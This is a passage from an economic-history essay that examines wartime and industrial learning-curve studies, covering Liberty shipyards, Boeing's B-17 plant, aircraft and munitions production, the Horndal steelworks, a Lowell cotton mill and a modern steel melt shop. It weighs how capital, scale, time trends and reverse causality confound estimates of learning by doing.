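The effect of the missing capital data can be seen only by estimating the same kind of equation for the same yards with and without capital, so it would be a mistake to apply that correction by comparing different studies. Even after the adjustment for capital, the exponent of 0.291 is higher than Rapping's average of 0.23, which had no such adjustment. The two equations divide output growth differently between scale and experience. Rapping's estimates implied very strong economies of scale, with a doubling of both labour and ways multiplying output by more than three, and attributing so much to scale may leave less to attribute to experience.

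The omission of capital also explains why adding a time trend had failed to expose the problem. At Calship, cumulative capital authorisations had a correlation of 0.91 with cumulative output (both in logarithms) but only 0.72 with the date. Cumulative output was thus the better proxy for the missing equipment, and its coefficient still picked up the effect of capital when the date was included in the regression. The 1997 paper shows that cumulative output and cumulative authorisations give similar results in Rapping's equation. Fitted to the Calship data, the equation gives an exponent of 0.30 on cumulative output, and an exponent of 0.34 on authorisations when they replace output.

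Such a close correlation also makes the corrected estimate less precise. The capital figures are a smoothed proxy, too. Each authorisation is dated to the day, but nobody recorded when each new crane came into use, so Thompson had to spread the spending over the following months. Errors in timing normally make the effect of capital look smaller and attribute some of it to cumulative output. If that happened here, the true experience exponent is lower than 0.291.

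As Thompson acknowledges, the equation still omits two other influences: the yards' training of workers and their adoption of new technology. A trade journal reported in 1942 that new automatic welding techniques were raising production by up to 100 per cent. If a yard bought the machines, their cost may appear in the capital figures, but a better way of using them would not. Formal training is a form of learning, but it differs from what a welder picks up by building ships, and a yard could have provided more of it without building more ships. If training and technology improved while output accumulated, the estimate of 0.291 includes part of their effect.

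None of this applies directly to the rest of the war economy, where capital was also growing. *Total factor productivity* is output relative to labour and capital together, so a factory does not raise it just by giving each worker more machines. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, an article in the *Economic History Review*, reports that this measure fell by 3.7 per cent a year in American manufacturing between 1941 and 1944, and argues that the emphasis on learning by doing has hidden the decline. A fall across all of manufacturing is compatible with real learning in the shipyards, but it is a reason not to treat a rise in ships per worker as evidence of the war's effect on productivity generally.

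### Did experience prompt the investment?

A defender of the original estimates could accept all the capital figures and still argue that the yards learned. Managers may have discovered what equipment to buy only by building ships, in which case the equipment was one way that learning raised productivity, and the larger exponent is correct.

Thompson answered by comparing when the Commission approved capital with when it ordered more ships. If the investment resulted from production experience, approvals should have followed as managers found one bottleneck after another. If the war drove it, approvals should have come in batches with new contracts. The 1997 paper gives the dates for Calship.

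| Date | Ships newly ordered from Calship | Capital approved |
|---|---|---|
| January 1941 and the following weeks | 31 | $4.8 million |
| April 1941 | 24 | $4.3 million |
| 16 January 1942 | 109 | $2.8 million |
| 16 June 1942 | 60 | $1.9 million |

In both 1942 cases, the contract and the capital have the same date. The January order followed the attack on Pearl Harbor, and the June order followed unexpectedly heavy losses to torpedoes in the Atlantic. One official wrote at the time that the January money was needed to speed up construction under the enlarged programme, and another wrote that the June money would raise deliveries to the yard's physical limits. Other yards gave almost identical reasons in their requests.

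This is good evidence that the war set the timing and much of the size of the investment, but weaker evidence that it determined what the money bought. In January 1942, when Calship had laid 19 keels and launched five ships, it used the new funds for prefabrication buildings and automatic welding. In June, with 50 keels laid, it bought larger cranes so that it could assemble bigger sections away from the hull. Someone had to judge that the yard would gain more from larger cranes than from another shipway, and that judgement may well have come from work on the first 50 ships.

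Congressional testimony by the Commission's vice-chairman, Howard Vickery, supports this reading. He said that requests for extra capital often came from people in the yards who had thought of something new they wanted. The historian Frederic Lane adds that Vickery himself went from yard to yard reporting what others were doing better, so some of the experience behind a yard's purchases came from other yards. Lane also records that the Commission preferred the West Coast yards for new orders because of their outstanding record. A yard that had learned quickly was then more likely to win a contract, which brought capital. Calship's order looks like an outside event, but it was partly a reward for the yard's earlier performance.

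The dated contracts also cover only part of the money. Besides the sums in the table, the Commission approved $8.2 million for Calship in other instalments between May 1941 and January 1943, but the working paper does not match these to individual orders. A further $4.7 million in April 1943 went mainly towards preparing the yard for the Victory ship, a heavier and more complex successor, and may not have made Liberty ships easier to build.

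The objection therefore still partly holds. Because the Commission needed the ships, the yards would probably have received most of the extra capital even without any learning, but they might have spent it less well. So the full effect of experience, including its effect through the choice of equipment, is above 0.291 and probably well below 0.493.

### Faster ships and cracked hulls

On the night of 16 January 1943, the tanker *Schenectady* broke almost in two while moored in calm water at a dock in Oregon. Several Liberty ships had already suffered serious fractures, but this fracture happened in full view of a large city. The Commission set up a board of investigation, which funded more than thirty research projects on the causes.

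Thompson counted 362 Liberty ships that developed fractures. (His working paper gives a slightly higher total, with 103 ships that suffered a fracture serious enough to sink or endanger them and 291 others with lesser cracks.) If a yard saves labour by welding badly, its hours per ship fall and the learning curve shows an improvement, even though the Commission is getting a worse ship.

There was plenty of bad welding. Some yards paid bonuses for fast work, and some welders responded by "slugging", which means laying loose metal in a joint and covering it with a thin weld. A Baltimore court convicted a young welder for it. At Calship, unskilled welders had friends take their qualifying tests. The American Bureau of Shipping, which coordinated safety inspections, also pushed for speed. In early 1942 it told yards and inspectors that finishing serviceable ships early mattered more to the country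 than full durability.

Thompson (1997) tested whether hastily built ships fractured more often, using the records of 306 standard Liberty ships from Calship, 63 of which eventually fractured. He related the chance of a fracture to the direct labour hours spent on the ship, its years of war service, the date its keel was laid, and whether that date fell after the design changes of spring 1943. Ships built with less labour fractured more often, even after allowing for the keel date. Among ships of the older design, cutting direct labour from 1.25 million hours to 350,000 raised the predicted chance of a fracture from about zero to almost one in three. The design changes reduced the predicted chance at 350,000 hours to about one in ten.

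The pattern does not prove that careless work caused the cracks. Automatic welding also saved labour, and investigators blamed its expanded use in late 1942 for weaker joints, so the equipment may have made some ships both quick to build and fragile. The success of the design changes shows that the original design was also partly at fault. The exact cause matters less for the learning curve, because in each case the later ship was a different product from the earlier one.

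To estimate how much of the productivity growth disappears when fractures are counted, Thompson converted each fracture into labour hours. He assumed that a serious one required 150,000 hours of repair and took away two months of service, out of an average of two and a half years, and that a lesser one required 50,000 hours and took away one month. For a ship that needed 450,000 hours to build, two months is a fifteenth of its working life, worth 30,000 hours, so a serious fracture amounts to 180,000 hours and a lesser one to 65,000. About 30 per cent of Calship's fractured ships had the serious kind, which gives an average of roughly 100,000 hours per fractured ship. With a three-in-ten chance of fracturing, the ship's expected loss is 30,000 hours, which raises its real labour requirement to 480,000.

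Calship's first ship took 1.73 million labour hours, so it makes little difference whether the later ship required 450,000 or 480,000. In the published study, the correction for quality is only about 5 per cent of productivity growth. The repair costs are guesses, though Thompson reports that varying them widely did not change the conclusion for Calship. They also leave out the danger to the crews, which can't be expressed in labour hours.

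### How one yard came to show no learning at all

Thompson's 1997 working paper reached a much more drastic conclusion than his 2001 article. After dividing Calship's productivity growth among its sources, he wrote that the exercise had "left no room for learning by doing". On average, only about 5 per cent of the fall in labour hours remained unexplained. Readers who meet this version first may think that the Liberty case has been completely overturned.

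Thompson began by setting aside the first 20 ships. Calship laid its first keel in May 1941, when much of the yard was still being built, and unfinished facilities hampered early ships at every yard. A yard in Maine had received five of its seven planned cranes by January 1942, and only three of them worked. Two of the four ships under construction there were being welded largely by hand. At Calship the 20th ship took 157 days from keel to delivery, and the 21st, begun two weeks later, took 119. Thompson concluded that the yard had become fully usable by then, and he attributed the entire 45 per cent cut in hours up to that point to its completion.

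Some of it surely was. But a learning curve is steepest at the start, and Calship's first 20 ships account for 4.3 of the 8.4 doublings of cumulative output in its run of 336. Any learning during those doublings was therefore counted as something else before the regression began.

For the remaining ships, he related hours per ship, adjusted for fractures, to the capital in use and total employment at the yard. He left cumulative output out of this equation, so learning could appear only in the variation that capital and employment did not explain. A 1 per cent increase in capital reduced hours per ship by 1.6 per cent, so doubling capital would cut them by two thirds. But capital and experience rose together at Calship, so this estimate of capital's effect also includes the effect of experience, just as Rapping's estimate for experience had included the effect of capital.

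The method of estimation made this worse. Because his figures for capital were imprecise, Thompson used cumulative output and the keel date as instrumental variables for capital, so he estimated its effect from the part of its movement that experience and the calendar could predict. This corrects for errors in the capital figures only if experience has no effect on hours except through capital, which was the question at issue. If the shipbuilders did learn, the procedure would have attributed the gains from their learning to capital.

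The published study avoids most of this by using data from six yards and including both capital and cumulative output in the same equation. The exponent on experience is then still well over half its original size. The 1997 result remains useful as a lower limit, because it shows how small the estimated learning effect becomes when an analyst resolves almost every doubt in favour of capital. Rapping's regressions favoured learning instead, and the Calship data fit both accounts closely.

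### How long the experience lasted

All these estimates assume that a yard never loses experience, since a ship built in 1941 counts as much towards cumulative output in 1944 as one just finished. Argote and colleagues found that the yards' knowledge depreciated rapidly, so cumulative output greatly overstates how much knowledge a yard retained. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, by kingcnut, quotes a summary that puts their estimate at 15 to 25 per cent a month. At that rate, a yard that stopped building would lose half its knowledge in two and a half to four months.

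Rapid forgetting would make the effect of experience even harder to separate from the effect of scale. If a yard loses a fifth of its accumulated experience each month and builds at a steady rate, its stock of experience settles at five months' output. A yard that builds at twice the rate then has twice the experience, so it is hard to tell from a regression whether it is productive because it has more experience or because it is bigger.

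A change in what a yard builds can also look like forgetting. Calship's labour hours became erratic while it built 30 tankers in mid-1943. An analyst who treated the tankers as ordinary Liberty ships would see an experienced workforce suddenly getting worse. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) again used archival data, this time to control for such changes in the product mix, and found much slower forgetting than earlier studies had reported. He put the rate at 3 to 6 per cent a month, according to the summary that kingcnut quotes, and wrote in his abstract that the true rate "may well be zero".

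## Wartime aircraft and munitions: capacity, time trends and military demand

For the Liberty yards, Thompson had to guess when each new crane came into use. Better records survive from Boeing's Plant No. 2 in Seattle, where the company built almost all its B-17 bombers. Mishina could date the plant's expansion to within a few months. He also had figures for part of 1944, when Boeing was still making B-17s but built fewer each month, which should help to separate the effects of experience and scale.

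### The B-17 at Plant No. 2

The economist Armen Alchian had already included this plant among the 22 airframe factories in his *Reliability of Progress Curves in Airframe Production* (1963). He found that learning curves did not predict labour hours reliably, and Mishina had the same problem.

In September 1941 Boeing delivered its first five B-17s of the mass-produced design, which took an average of 142,837 direct labour hours each. Deliveries peaked at 362 in March 1944. Hours per plane fell to a low of 15,316 in August 1944, then rose to 21,357 by December, when Boeing delivered only 100 planes. The simple learning curve, with an exponent of 0.472, errs in the same direction for months at a time, which usually means that the equation lacks a variable.

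New equipment could have caused the fall in hours per plane, so Mishina built a monthly series for the plant's capital. He spread the cost of each expansion evenly from the month when Boeing moved into the new space to the month when builders finished it. From April 1944 he reduced the total linearly, because Boeing was converting the building to make a larger bomber, the B-29. Of the $17.4 million that Boeing added at the plant between 1940 and 1945, 69 per cent was in place by the end of 1941 and 96 per cent by the end of 1942. Boeing had planned for 75 planes a month but at the peak built nearly five times that number with almost the same equipment, so new capital explains little of the fall in hours per plane after 1942.

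Individual workers do not seem to have become steadily more skilled either. The direct workforce stayed near 17,000 from early 1942, but its members changed. Experienced men enlisted or became supervisors, and the number of women at the plant rose from under 1,000 in 1941 to 16,000 by early 1944. In the best months, most people on the shop floor were fairly new to factory work. The plane did not become simpler. Boeing made 1,549 engineering changes to the three mass-produced versions, mostly to fix weaknesses found in combat, and the extra armament made the plane harder to assemble.

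Mishina's explanation is that planes moved through the building faster. The number of unfinished planes on the floor equals monthly output multiplied by the months each plane spends there. If the floor has room for 150 planes, the plant delivers 100 a month when each stays a month and a half, and 300 a month when each stays half a month. At Boeing the average stay fell from 1.48 months in late 1942 to 0.48 months in 1944. Managers divided the plane into more, smaller sections so that more people could work on it at once without getting in each other's way. They also introduced templates and clearer procedures, which made parts fit more often, so workers spent less of their time waiting for parts or reworking them.

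All this took a good deal of office work, which a learning curve for direct labour leaves out. Boeing's production planning and control staff grew from 200 people in January 1939 to 2,960 in January 1945, although the later figure includes some who worked on the B-29. Some of the saving in direct hours therefore required extra indirect hours.

### Record output in place of cumulative output

Mishina then tried to measure what kind of experience mattered. His equation was

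hours per plane = constant × (capital per labour hour)^(−α) × (monthly output)^(−β) × (experience)^(−γ)

The term for monthly output represents economies of scale. He tried three measures of experience, which were months elapsed, cumulative output, and the plant's highest monthly output to date. He called the effect of this record output "learning by stretching". Managers have to reorganise production to set a new record, and the improved organisation stays in place even if output later falls.

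| Equation | Exponent on cumulative output | Exponent on record output |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative output only | 0.47 | not included |
| Cumulative output, capital and monthly output | 0.29 | not included |
| Record output, capital and monthly output | not included | 0.53 |
| Both measures, capital and monthly output | 0.05 | 0.44 |

Controlling for capital and scale lowers the exponent on cumulative output from 0.47 to 0.29, so a doubling of cumulative output cuts hours by 18 per cent instead of 28. Also controlling for record output lowers the exponent to 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

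The predicted effect of an order depends on the choice of measure. Suppose a plant has built 1,200 planes, never more than 50 in a month, and the air force orders another 1,200. If cumulative output is the right measure, with an exponent of 0.29, learning cuts hours by 18 per cent by the end of the order, however long the work takes. If record output is the right measure, with an exponent of 0.53, there is no learning as long as the plant stays at 50 a month, but learning cuts hours by 31 per cent if it goes up to 100 a month.

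The equation explains 97 or 98 per cent of the variation in hours whether experience is measured by elapsed time, cumulative output or record output. Elapsed time fits slightly better than the other two, but the differences are too small to settle which measure is best. Mishina preferred record output because of the pattern of the errors. Elapsed time and cumulative output never stop rising, so equations that use them predict too few hours whenever actual hours stop falling, whereas record output can stay level. A standard test found correlated errors in the equations with elapsed time and cumulative output, and was inconclusive for the equation with record output.

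This is weak evidence for rejecting cumulative output. During the first 31 months, while production was expanding, record output and monthly output had a correlation of 0.996. Nearly all the information that separates learning by stretching from economies of scale therefore comes from the last nine months, when Boeing was also converting the plant to the B-29. Mishina acknowledges that confusion during the conversion could have hidden real learning.

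A plant that has built 4,500 planes and builds another 2,000 adds only about half a doubling of cumulative output, which lowers hours by 10 per cent at an exponent of 0.29. By Mishina's own estimate of scale economies, the drop from about 260 planes in August 1944 to 100 in December would have raised hours by 31 per cent, enough to hide that reduction. Hours had also kept falling for five months after the output record of March 1944, even though learning by stretching should have stopped then.

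Record output is also open to reverse causality. In a comment printed with Mishina's study, the economist Ross Thomson (not the Thompson of the Liberty ship studies) points out that earlier learning by managers could have raised both output and productivity. The problem is worse if total labour hours are fixed, because a plant can then deliver more planes only by spending fewer hours on each. Every new record then comes with a fall in hours per plane, whatever the cause.

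Thomson also divides the period at mid-1942. Before then, labour productivity grew by about 14 per cent a month, while new equipment was coming into use and the plant was filling up. Afterwards it grew by about 4 per cent a month. Mishina's argument that equipment does not explain the fall in hours is strong for the later period, but much of the fall came in the earlier one.

### Plants already working at their limits

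Boeing was short of floor space and labour, which may have forced its managers to find better methods, but we cannot tell from one plant whether it did. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) uses monthly reports from 61 American aircraft plants to compare those under heavy strain with those with spare capacity. The data cover 83 aircraft models and 204 combinations of plant and model.

Ilzetzki argues that most earlier work on wartime learning overlooked reverse causality. Military buyers favoured the plants they expected to deliver quickly, as the Maritime Commission did with its shipyards. When he ran the usual learning regressions on his data, he found that productivity had often begun to rise before the extra production that was supposed to explain it.

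He therefore used an instrumental variable, which for a fighter plant was the number of fighters that all the other plants produced in the same month. The armed forces chose between fighters and bombers mainly on military grounds, so a shift towards fighters brought orders to good and bad fighter plants alike. The method could still fail if a new technique spread through all the fighter plants at once, because the technique would raise both the other plants' output and this plant's productivity.

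In the average plant, a 1 per cent increase in demand raised total factor productivity by about a third of a per cent. Ilzetzki adjusted this measure for how intensively the plant used its capital, so running the same machines for a second shift does not count as a productivity gain. Mishina's capital series has no such adjustment. Over the year after a rise in demand, productivity grew 60 to 100 per cent more in plants that had been using their capacity heavily at the start of the war. Ilzetzki measured capacity use by shifts, weekly hours per worker, and wages and labour shortages in the surrounding area.

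Ilzetzki's explanation is that a plant with idle machines can meet a new order by switching them on. If the machines already run day and night, each extra plane becomes very expensive, and managers have more to gain from changing their methods. The records give this some support. When orders rose, heavily used plants moved about 10 per cent of their production hours to outside feeder plants within six months, while plants with slack did not. The heavily used plants were also more likely to replace nearly handmade production with production lines, although Ilzetzki calls that evidence only suggestive.

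If cumulative output alone drove productivity, the same proportional increase in it should have helped strained and slack plants about equally. The difference between them supports Mishina's view that pressure on capacity matters. But the instrument deals only with the orders. The strain was not randomly assigned, and the plants that were busiest at the start of the war may also have had the best managers. The figure of one third is also not an experience exponent, because it relates productivity to current demand rather than cumulative output.

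### A demand shock across hundreds of products

In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond and colleagues studied munitions production much more widely. They treated the war as a natural experiment because military need set the demand. According to an official review of army purchasing in 1943, "the criterion is not low costs but victory".

Wartime orders also rose and then fell, which weakened the usual correlation between cumulative output and time. Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at about 400 a month in September 1943 and dropped sharply by the following spring. Labour hours per car still kept falling, which economies of scale cannot explain. Lafond and colleagues cite Asher's 1956 airframe study for the same point.

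Demand depended less on cost for a whole class of weapons than for a single plant. In March 1942 the War Production Board, which coordinated war industry, made speed of delivery its first criterion for placing contracts, which probably favored productive plants. Lafond and colleagues accept that the prospect of repeat orders weakens their argument at the level of the firm, but they reply that most manufacturers were working near capacity, which left the government little choice of supplier. Ilzetzki's results suggest that the government had enough choice to distort the estimates for individual aircraft plants.

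The study has three sets of data.

| Data set | What it contains | Measure of cost | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 152 series: 124 for aircraft, 23 for Ford products, 5 for ships | Labour hours per unit | Monthly, 1940–45 |
| Munitions | 523 products | Unit cost at one early and one late date | Between August 1942 and August 1945 |
| Contracts | 10 indices for the War Department and its branches | Contract prices | Monthly, January 1942 to August 1945 |

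The costs of the 523 products come from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the American National Archives. She and her co-authors matched these costs to official monthly production figures.

Experience and time were still correlated, with coefficients of 0.81 in the labour data, 0.59 in the munitions data and 0.86 in the contract data. These correlations are lower than in most earlier studies, but too high to fit the journal abstract's description of "weak".

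### What remained after adding a time trend

Lafond and colleagues first compared cost and experience directly within each labour series. With experience alone in the equation, the exponent was 0.33, which gives the 20 per cent learning rate familiar from Wright's aeroplanes. They preferred an equation in changes, because the errors in the first version were strongly correlated from month to month:

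change in log cost = −h − b × (change in log cumulative output)

As in Nordhaus's model, b is the experience exponent and h is the rate of outside progress. The table gives the exponent without h, the exponent with it, and the share of the average cost decline that h accounts for. (With only two dates per product, the munitions data required a slightly different version of the method.)

| Data set | Exponent without a trend | Exponent with a trend | Learning rate with a trend | Trend's share of cost decline |
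|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 0.253 | 0.217 | 14% | 33% |
| Munitions | 0.098 | 0.055 | 4% | 60% |
| Contracts | 0.189 | 0.106 | 7% | 54% |

In the labour data, hours per unit fell by an average of 6.6 per cent a month, and the time trend accounts for 2.2 percentage points of that. Current monthly output had almost no separate effect in any of the three data sets, so there was no convincing sign of economies of scale. Adding the trend did not produce the wild swings that Nordhaus found in American industry data, at least for most of the individual labour series.

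These numbers come from the 2020 working paper. In the abstract of the 2022 *Journal of Economic History* version, Lafond and colleagues kept their main conclusion that experience and outside progress both mattered, "in roughly similar proportions". The *Online Appendix for "Can stimulating demand drive costs down?"* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2021) uses the same data and the same assumptions about pre-war experience.

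### How much the result depends on the method

The results described as "roughly similar" vary widely, even within one data set. In the labour data, the trend's share of a third comes from the equation in changes. The direct comparison of levels gives a trend of only about 0.4 per cent a month, which would be about 6 per cent of the average decline. Replacing current experience with experience up to the month before lowers the exponent from 0.217 to 0.109 and raises the trend to 3.6 per cent a month, or about 55 per cent of the decline.

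Using the previous month's experience may remove a spurious link between labour hours per unit and cumulative output. Hours per unit are total hours divided by output, so if a clerk records ten extra trucks in March, hours per truck look too low that month and cumulative output looks too high, which resembles learning. Using February's experience breaks the link but misses anything workers learned quickly in March. Lafond and colleagues separately used earlier values of output and experience as instruments and found little change in their results. The true exponent could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.3.

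The munitions and contract results also depend on pre-war output. Few records existed for individual products, so Lafond and colleagues assumed that pre-war experience was a fixed fraction of each product's wartime output. American firms had built about 62,000 aircraft before the war and 296,000 during it, so every aircraft model got a fraction of about 0.21. For example, firms built 680 P-61 Black Widow fighters during the war, so they treated the model as if about 140 already existed when the war began. For trucks the fraction was 1.99, based on vehicle registrations. They made no such correction in the main labour estimates.

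These fractions can change an exponent a good deal. Suppose a truck becomes 10 per cent cheaper between its first and last wartime unit. With a fraction of 1.99, cumulative output has grown by only half, so the implied exponent is 0.26. If the relevant pre-war experience was half as large, cumulative output has doubled and the exponent is 0.15. Varying the assumptions often increased the trend's share of the decline, but only implausible values raised it above about 70 per cent.

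The contract prices are the weakest of the three sets. The main regression uses only seven of the ten indices, omitting the combined totals and the Quartermaster Corps, which bought goods such as clothing and whose prices rose. The remaining exponent of 0.106 is not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The regression also assumes that outside progress was equally fast for medical supplies, radios and aircraft. When Lafond and colleagues allowed each branch its own trend, the effect of experience disappeared. The new estimate was too imprecise to rule out the original figure, and the labour result held up under the same test.

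None of the data sets includes capital or research spending for each product, and the Liberty yards showed that a time trend may not make up for missing capital figures. Labour hours in the study fell about eight times as fast as unit costs, partly because the labour data mainly cover aircraft, and perhaps also because firms gave workers more equipment. Lafond and colleagues cite Scott-Kemmis and Bell's *The mythology of learning-by-doing in World War II airframe and ship production* (2010) among the works that stress the added equipment. They also note that missing research data could inflate both the experience exponent and the trend, though much military research went into improving weapons and may have made each one more expensive.

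The trend is hard to interpret. A rate of 2.2 per cent a month cuts labour hours by 23 per cent a year, far more than ordinary technical progress would. The trend probably includes the effects of new equipment and of methods that plants copied from one another. If those methods came from other plants' production, some of the fall in hours counted as a time trend was due to experience elsewhere. Lafond and colleagues looked for such an effect by adding total war production to the equation, but found no consistent effect.

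### Reconciling Boeing with the wider data

Lafond and colleagues say that Mishina's rejection of cumulative output does not generalise to their data. Both findings can be true, because the exponent of 0.217 is an average over very different series. Some exponents in the labour data are far larger, and others are close to zero or have the wrong sign. A plant where cumulative output had no effect of its own would fall well within that range.

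Mishina himself expected plants to differ. He contrasts the open floor of Boeing's Plant No. 2, which managers could rearrange as output grew, with Ford's B-24 bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan. Ford installed heavy permanent dies, complex machine tools and moving conveyors, and designed the whole process for a large output from the outset. The plant was slow to start because engineers had to solve many small technical problems, but he argues that it had little room to improve once it reached the efficiency built into the design. Fitted curves would therefore show hours falling at both plants, but for different reasons.

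Experience also has different meanings in these studies. Lafond and colleagues use it for anything that improves as a firm makes more of a product, including research and better organisation. If Boeing's managers learned to move planes through the building faster because they had to build more of them, Lafond and colleagues would count that as an effect of experience. Mishina does not dispute that such learning took place, but he denies that it came from workers' repeated practice or that every additional plane contributed to it.

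The wider study also has no term for record output. While a plant is expanding, its record output and cumulative output rise together, so the estimated effect of one may include the effect of the other. Hours on Ford's armoured car kept falling after production had peaked, which suggests that record output is not the only factor, but the time trend could also explain the fall. The 152 labour series include many plateaus and cutbacks, when cumulative output keeps rising but record output does not, and most of these did not coincide with the conversion of Plant No. 2 to the B-29. Lafond and colleagues have published a replication package, so another researcher could add record output to their equation and test Mishina's explanation on many plants rather than one.

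## Plants with little new equipment: Horndal, Lawrence, a steel mill and a car plant

Mishina could rule out new machines as the main cause of Boeing's later progress because he knew when each expansion of the plant came into use. An analyst without such records can look instead for a plant that bought almost no equipment. If machines per worker do not grow, leaving them out of the regression does not bias the estimated learning rate. Economists have therefore given a lot of attention to the few plants where productivity rose while the equipment stayed the same.

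### The Horndal steelworks

The best-known example is the Horndal works in central Sweden, which the Swedish economist Erik Lundberg described in 1961. For 15 years from the mid-1930s, its owners paid for little beyond minor repairs and replacing broken equipment. Output per worker still rose by about 2 per cent a year, or roughly 35 per cent over the period. According to Chicago Booth's *Capitalisn't*, Lundberg called this a case of "pure productivity".

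Arrow cited Horndal in 1962 as an example of learning from experience, and economists now use "Horndal effect" for any gradual rise in output without significant investment. But the case fits Arrow's own theory badly, because he measured experience by cumulative gross investment (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2012, *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*). Horndal invested almost nothing, so by that measure it gained almost no experience.

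Cumulative output grows even in a plant without investment, but if the plant is old it grows by only a small percentage each year. Suppose a steelworks has produced at a steady rate for 50 years. Fifteen more years add 30 per cent to its cumulative output. If productivity rises 35 per cent over those 15 years, the implied exponent is 1.13, which means that doubling cumulative output would more than double productivity. If the analyst starts counting only in the last of the first 50 years, cumulative output grows sixteenfold and the exponent is only 0.11. With steady output, a learning curve also predicts that annual gains will shrink, so a constant gain of 2 per cent a year looks more like a time trend.

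In 1992 the economic historian Mats Genberg re-examined the Horndal plant's record from 1927 to 1952, when productivity grew by an average of 2.5 per cent a year. According to *Small steps for workers, a giant leap for productivity* (Hendel and Spiegel, 2013), he attributed the growth to minor alterations to the equipment, changes in organisation and greater effort by the workers. A plant that spends little on equipment may therefore still have changed its machines. If a mechanic moves a guide rail so that steel bars stop jamming, the plant may record the cost as a repair even though the machine has become more productive.

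Effort is also a confound, because payrolls record the hours people work but not how hard they work. If people work a little harder each year, output per hour rises along with cumulative output even if nobody's skill has changed.

### Three explanations for one cotton mill

Paul David found a similar rise in productivity between 1835 and 1856 at a Lawrence Company mill in Lowell, Massachusetts. In work published in 1973 and 1975, he attributed it to learning from experience, as Arrow had for Horndal. Hendel and Spiegel report that Lazonick and Brush (1985), in *The horndal effect in early U.S. manufacturing*, instead attributed the gains to social factors and better relations between managers and workers.

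Changes of this kind can raise output by making people work harder. Suppose a loom weaves 30 yards of cloth a day and each weaver minds two looms. The overseer gives one weaver a third loom and she keeps all three running, which raises her output from 60 yards to 90. She may manage this because practice has made her quicker at mending broken threads. Or she may have had the skill all along, and now works without pausing because the overseer insists or because she thinks the new piece rate is fair. The mill's figures for cloth and hours would be the same in either case.

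Employers called this practice the stretch-out. In a 2003 study of the 1842 stretch-out at Lowell, James Bessen argued that the mill's productivity rose because it switched to more experienced workers. That is an effect of experience, but not necessarily of the mill's own cumulative output, because a mill could hire women who had learned to weave elsewhere. If novices weave 60 yards a day and experienced weavers 90, raising the experienced share of the workforce from one third to two thirds lifts the average from 70 yards to 80.

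The stretch-out also shows that machines per worker can grow even when the number of machines is fixed. If a mill with 300 looms cuts its weavers from 150 to 100, the number of looms per weaver rises by 50 per cent. Output per worker, the measure that made Horndal famous, can then rise through capital deepening without any investment.

A single mill's totals are weak evidence for choosing among these explanations, because skill, discipline and the make-up of the workforce can all change gradually over twenty years. Records for individual weavers would help more. If the same woman, on the same looms and at the same rate of pay, wove more cloth each year, a change in the make-up of the workforce could not explain it, and effort would be a less likely cause.

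### A furnace that made almost twice as much steel

Hendel and Spiegel obtained much more detailed records from a melt shop, the part of a steel mill that melts scrap and casts it into bars called billets. Their data run from January 1997 to September 2008, with daily figures from 2001. The shop made one standard product in the same furnace throughout, working three shifts around the clock, and staff turnover was low. Records of total working hours cover 2001 to mid-2005. Hours stayed roughly constant over that period while output grew by 18 per cent, so fewer workers per machine cannot explain the gain.

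The shop melts steel in batches called heats, each taking about an hour. Daily output is the product of three factors, all of which rose: the share of time the shop operates, the number of heats in a full day of operation, and the tons of billets per heat.

| Component | 1997 | January–September 2008 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time in operation | 78.4% | 96.0% | 22.5% |
| Heats per full day of operation | 17.3 | 23.7 | 37% |
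| Tons of billets per heat | 23.6 | 26.9 | 13.9% |
| Tons of billets per day | 321 | 613 | 91% |

The equipment did change somewhat. The owner invested about $25 million over the period, some 3 per cent of the value of the billets produced. Major upgrades required a shutdown, so Hendel and Spiegel looked for jumps in output after each long shutdown, as well as when the owner changed the workers' bonus scheme. They then compared the sum of the statistically significant jumps with the total increase of 292 tons a day.

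By this method, investment accounts for 44 tons, or 15 per cent of the increase, and the bonus for 53 tons, or 18 per cent. The other 195 tons, two thirds of the increase, remain unexplained. Value added at constant prices, which allows for the extra scrap and energy, rose by 64 per cent. Investment and incentives again leave more than 60 per cent of that gain unexplained.

The division of the gains between investment and incentives is doubtful. From June 2001, workers on all three shifts earned a bonus for each ton above a threshold of 18 tons an hour, but introducing the bonus had no detectable effect on output. The gains came after the owner raised the threshold in March 2003 and July 2005. The shop had replaced a transformer about five weeks before the first change and three months before the second. If the workers needed time to get the best out of each transformer, the regression attributed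 part of the transformer's effect to the bonus. Hendel and Spiegel hoped that the delays would separate the two effects, but they also conclude that output may respond slowly to investment, in which case the delays would not do so.

The method counts only jumps, so the unexplained two thirds may also include slow responses. Managers wanted the bonus to make people "run rather than walk" and to encourage the group to push out its weakest members. Either effect could take months and would then look like steady, unexplained progress. Bonus payments grew from about 35 per cent of base pay in 2001 to about 60 per cent in 2008, although higher output would have raised them anyway. But the bonus cannot account for the whole increase in output, because nearly half of it had come by 2001, the year the scheme began, when output averaged about 459 tons a day.

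### Trial and error at the melt shop

The managers credited a long series of small experiments, which Hendel and Spiegel call "tweaking". The staff could not redesign the equipment, but they could change how they used it. A thicker protective lining lasts for more heats but leaves less room for scrap. A longer electric arc melts the scrap faster but may damage the lining. A bigger load of scrap yields more steel per heat but is more likely to break an electrode and stop production. The best compromise differs between melt shops, even those with the same equipment, so the staff had to find it by trial and error.

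The new managers also changed how the shop dealt with stoppages. Planned maintenance fell from one day a week in 1997 to about eight hours every two weeks. Under the previous owner, workers had tended to ask the chief executive what to do about unexpected problems, but the new managers let them decide more for themselves.

Hendel and Spiegel admit that they have no direct evidence that tweaking caused the unexplained growth. They infer this from the managers' accounts and the gradual rise in output, but learning through repetition could also explain the gradual rise.

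To test that explanation, they regressed monthly output on cumulative output, a time trend and the dates of the investments and bonus changes. The exponent on cumulative output was 0.23 and not statistically significant. They took this as evidence that experience in the usual sense did not drive the gains. If it had, productivity should have been unusually high in months when cumulative output was unusually high for the date.

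The estimate is too imprecise for that conclusion. Its standard error is about 0.5, so the data are compatible with both no learning and an exponent of 1. The time trend was not significant either, as one would expect if collinearity prevented the regression from separating learning from the trend. Hendel and Spiegel also counted cumulative output only from January 1997, although the shop had been running for years. This makes experience appear to grow very fast in the first months and may have distorted the result further.

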